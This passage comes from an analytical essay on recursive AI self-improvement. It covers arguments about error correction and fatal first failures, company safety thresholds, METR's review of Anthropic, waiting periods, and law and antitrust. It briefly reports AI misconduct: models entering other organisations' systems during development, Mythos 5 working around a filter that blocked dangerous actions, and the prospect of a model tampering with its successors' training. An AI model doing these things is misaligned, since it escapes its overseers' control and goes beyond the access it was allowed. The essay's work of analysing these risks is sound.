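Narayanan and Kapoor expect to have time for this because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. As the cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improved them further, but safety limited how much each round could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems will likewise have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. In that case, staged release would largely happen without a special rule, and regulation could fill the gaps.

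Their examples also show the importance of detecting errors. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been both cautious and successful, while Cruise and Uber lost ground partly because of their safety problems. Social media companies faced much less pressure over safety because social harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm.

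Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from using AI products rather than developing them, which is the weakest part of their view when applied to self-improving AI. Anthropic's incidents took place during development, so slow adoption didn't protect the organisations whose systems the models entered. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research long before a hospital would consider using it. However, ordinary network security, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would have prevented the incidents.

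*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is weak evidence about later effects, especially if AI speeds up its own development.

### When the first serious error is fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that correction can't make superhuman AI safe, because people learn from failures only if they survive them. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

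In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses the example of Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Engineers couldn't go there to repair it, so they had designed it to receive software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. Rolling back an AI system has the same weakness if an error can disable the rollback mechanism.

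Yudkowsky also argues that tests can't fully reproduce the conditions that matter. The Mars Observer spacecraft was lost in 1993, probably because leaked fuel vapours had built up in its pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and then exploded. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions exactly. Similarly, good behaviour by an AI system too weak to overpower its makers doesn't show how a system that could overpower them would behave. This difference remains even if progress from one to the other is gradual.

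Fallibility matters much more if errors are fatal. Suppose every new AI system carries a 1 per cent chance of an error that kills everyone. The chance of surviving 50 such systems is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 is under 1 per cent. Developers might learn from survivable errors how to reduce the risk, but nobody would be left to learn from a fatal one. If the argument is right, developers should avoid building such systems, because better ways of correcting errors would come too late.

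According to Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says that the book describes accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

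The same reviewer accepts that this selection makes sense if there is a single threshold beyond which failure is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer thinks experience with AI so far doesn't support this picture, but that experience is weak evidence either way, because a climber would find the lower rungs safe whether or not the top one explodes. Evidence about whether AI systems resist correction, and whether they could succeed, would be more useful.

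### Correcting errors at ten times the speed

Correction could also fail without an intelligence explosion or a single fatal threshold. Ord warns that a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous by itself. If people needed six months to notice and fix a new kind of failure, AI would advance in that time by as much as it used to in five years. A company that used to release one model a year would release one about every five weeks, leaving a tenth of the time to test each version.

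Ord expects AI capabilities to speed up more than safety research, discussion within companies or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from harm done by systems of intermediate power, and one AI system with the wrong goals might deliberately corrupt all its successors. AI could speed up checking too. If AI progress and every part of correction both became ten times faster, AI would advance no further than it does now before people fixed an error. But experience with real users would still take months to gather.

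One response is to slow down certain actions. In Luuk's simulation of a purely digital field, a highly intelligent agent made all the available discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten steps required slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because the same wait slows the faster agent by a larger proportion. For example, if one agent needs 10 hours and the other 86, adding a 32-hour wait to each brings their totals to 42 and 118.

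Luuk therefore recommends limiting which actions agents can take and how much damage they can do, not just how intelligent they are. This works only if agents can't get around the limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried to do something similar in another way. Its attempts were fairly simple, and Anthropic expects the filter would have stopped most of them.

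### The cost of caution

Regulators are fallible too, and delay can do harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

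Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for rules that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They consider controls on AI brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions may provide only months of delay. But attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Building the resilience they prefer requires money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government has done little of it.

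*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disagrees with their view of AI but shares some of their caution about restrictions. It warns against slowing the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

A delay is usually easier to reverse than a release. A company can publish a model next month if its worries prove unfounded, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Delay can also do permanent harm, however, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. Fallibility is therefore a reason to wait only where a mistaken release would do more harm, or harm that is harder to undo, than a mistaken delay.

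Since regulators also make mistakes, the same argument supports rules that they can test on a small scale and change later. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures would help people learn from errors they survive, but wouldn't be enough if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious error would be fatal.

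## Rules and company policies for AI that builds AI

Most rules for AI that builds AI are promises companies made about their own conduct. Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when its models reach them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

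### What counts as automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold that the company can cross in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the best stretch of at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
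- The automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. That is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April because readers could have taken it to mean either one.

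The July revision considered a case in which AI doubles the speed of research but progress doesn't accelerate. This could happen if ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would run at half its old pace, and AI brought it back to the old pace. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. It added that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision makes sense for a test of acceleration, but it means that AI could account for half of a company's progress without the company meeting the threshold. A model that tampered with its successor's training would be just as dangerous in that company, so the policy needs its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

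OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI's models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. The first is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second is for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

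| Company | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case depends heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway | Stronger security, closer monitoring of AI development, and outside review |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | At High, no release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
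| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

A twofold speed-up would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is fivefold. Of two companies with the same speed-up, one could therefore tell the public that it had crossed its threshold while the other said it had not.

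People inside the company make the decision in all three cases. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report listed no outside evaluator. It adds that OpenAI never defined which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. Its risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but there is no separate tier for self-improvement.

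### When Anthropic has promised to stop

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI describes how a rewrite in February 2026 substantially changed the policy. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
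- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic is free to pause at other times but hasn't promised to. Its reason is that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a real problem, but it leaves Anthropic with no promise to pause in a close race against a careless rival, when a promise would matter most. The first situation will also be rare if, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes, leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

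### METR's review of the July models

METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible, because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement was over the very small gap between METR's figure, 1.97, and the threshold, 2. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than publicly describing the speed-up as less than two, as Anthropic did. The rough methods available to METR cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If the errors are equally likely in either direction, a best estimate of 1.97 means nearly even odds that the true figure is above 2. A company that waits for its best estimate to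 pass the threshold will therefore, about half the time, cross it without knowing. It would be safer to act once the chance of having crossed it reaches, say, one in four.

Days before METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it.

This was the second time METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but not its argument. In its review of the company's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate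 research before fully automating it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes how much the August report reveals but expects companies to change thresholds that their models cross without obvious harm. Anthropic has already revised its threshold for automated research three times in 2026. A company may do this because it has learned something or because the old wording has become inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They could tell more easily if the company reported its results under both the old and the new wording for a year or so.

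### How much changes between reviews

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. As research speeds up, more changes between reports. If progress runs at twice the old pace, six months brings as much change as a year did before, and at ten times the old pace it brings as much as five years did.

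| Time between reviews | Old-pace progress at 2 times the speed | At 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

METR's review shows how far reviews can already lag behind AI development. It appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, it had by then made more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

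Shorter intervals help only up to a point. If progress became ten times faster, six months' worth of change would happen in about 18 days. Reviewers would then need to report every 18 days to keep up, but Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days just to comment on a report. The company also found in 2024 that testing every three months led its staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

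Companies could instead schedule reviews by the amount of progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after the main training run. With the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's example, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months. At ten times that pace it takes 23 days, so the review would still come when it was needed, but it would have to be much quicker. The current policy keeps part of this idea by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The company could delay that deadline by putting off the decision.

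Reviewers could use AI to work faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of its main risk assessment. That review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

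The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue during the delay. But the delay could have benefits that the estimate doesn't measure. For example, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next model harder to steal, that would help even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

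Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants all AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days and compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.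 The 60-day wait would provide about four months. (The 37 days and the 2 to 3 days don't conflict, since one is the effect of a wait after every new model and the other of a single late training run.)

The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing down to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

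One advantage of a waiting period is that it adds little delay while progress is slow, since 14 days is about 4 per cent of a generation that lasts a year but 40 per cent of one that lasts five weeks. If nobody could get round it, it would also set a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth. But a 14-day minimum still allows 26 generations a year, so the length of the wait matters far more than whether there is one. Companies can also get round the wait by improving the scaffold of an older model in the meantime.

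### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider. It also treats AI that creates or improves other AI on its own as a possible source of loss of control. The code contains no figure like Anthropic's doubling, and developers define their own risk tiers and explain them to the EU's AI Office.

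California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no threshold for automated research. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last duty is the most relevant to self-improvement, because a model can do research inside a company for months without going on sale. But the law defines catastrophic risk by the harm that could result, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so very fast research counts only if it could lead to such harm.

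New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't set a threshold for automated research either.

A legal threshold based on training compute also weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. A company could then build an equally capable model that the law doesn't cover. This happens under gradual progress too, but successful self-improvement would speed it up.

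The US federal government has set no comparable rule. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He has since softened a little, and Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), reported that he didn't mind guardrails if they don't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later Bloomberg, in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

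### Why companies find it hard to wait together

A company that would like to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. It argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Two companies each decide whether to start. Each one that starts adds an independent 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which both value at −100. If there is no catastrophe, a company that starts alone gains 5 and the one left behind loses 15. If both start or both wait, neither gains an advantage. On average, a company can expect:

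| | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −23.5 |
| Company starts | −5.5 | −19 |

In this example, each company does better by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to wait or to start, but both do far worse if they both start than if they both wait. Mutual doubt is enough to begin the race, even if neither company is reckless. Proof that a rival is waiting would therefore be very valuable, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on such proof.

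Getting the proof may create legal trouble. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, though each may slow down on its own. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

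The experts' caution is reasonable, since an exemption for slowing down together could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices high. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid this problem, because companies wouldn't have to make agreements with each other. But it would bind only companies within its jurisdiction, and Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

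### Proposals and what they assume

Some proposals make sense only if self-improvement could run away. Others would be worth adopting even if AI progress stayed gradual.

Measuring how far AI has automated research belongs in the second group. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track measures such as the share of research spending that goes on computing power instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI subverts its instructions. They also ask whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which matters at any pace of progress. No single measure would be enough, since the share spent on computing power could rise just because a company was running more experiments. But several together would make it easier to estimate how much AI, hiring and chips each contributed to progress, which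 METR could do only by judgement.

Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, meaning how long they take to produce a better scaffold, a further-trained model and a fully retrained one. This would take even less effort. A steady fall in these times would be an early sign of an intelligence explosion, so the figures are most valuable to people who take that possibility seriously. If progress is gradual, they would still help regulators decide how often to conduct reviews. Companies would need a common definition of a successor, since otherwise one might count every small update and another only major releases.

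In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on how a company sets up its AI doesn't require measuring the pace of progress first. For example, stronger safeguards might apply whenever an AI system can change its successor's training without a person's approval. The case for such a rule doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because a bad change can pass from one model to the next even if new models arrive slowly. But a company might divide the work among several systems so that none of them meets the threshold.

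*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Amodei's principles for legislation one by one. They include risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access, all of which are useful under gradual progress. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were close to a trial of such evaluators, and the redactions that followed suggest that a law would need to settle what they may publish. The principles also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is much less useful unless research could accelerate by itself.

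Limits on research compute need the strongest justification because they slow useful work along with dangerous work. Suppose a rule halved the chips a company may use for research. If people did all the research, and its pace were proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, progress would slow by 27 per cent. If AI did all the research, running on the same chips as the experiments, the rule would halve both the number of AI workers and the compute for experiments, so the pace would halve. The limit therefore slows progress more as research becomes more automated. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve, since chips that run models three times as efficiently can do three times as much research. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and would need a way to check what the chips were doing.

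Some critics want to go further. When heads of state issued a joint statement on controlling frontier AI, Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded by calling for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe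 that nobody could build AI safely.

The case for a pause doesn't strictly depend on an intelligence explosion. If nobody knows how to control superhuman AI, reaching it slowly is dangerous too, although going slowly leaves more time to learn and negotiate. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make such systems safe, which can't be determined by measuring the pace of research.
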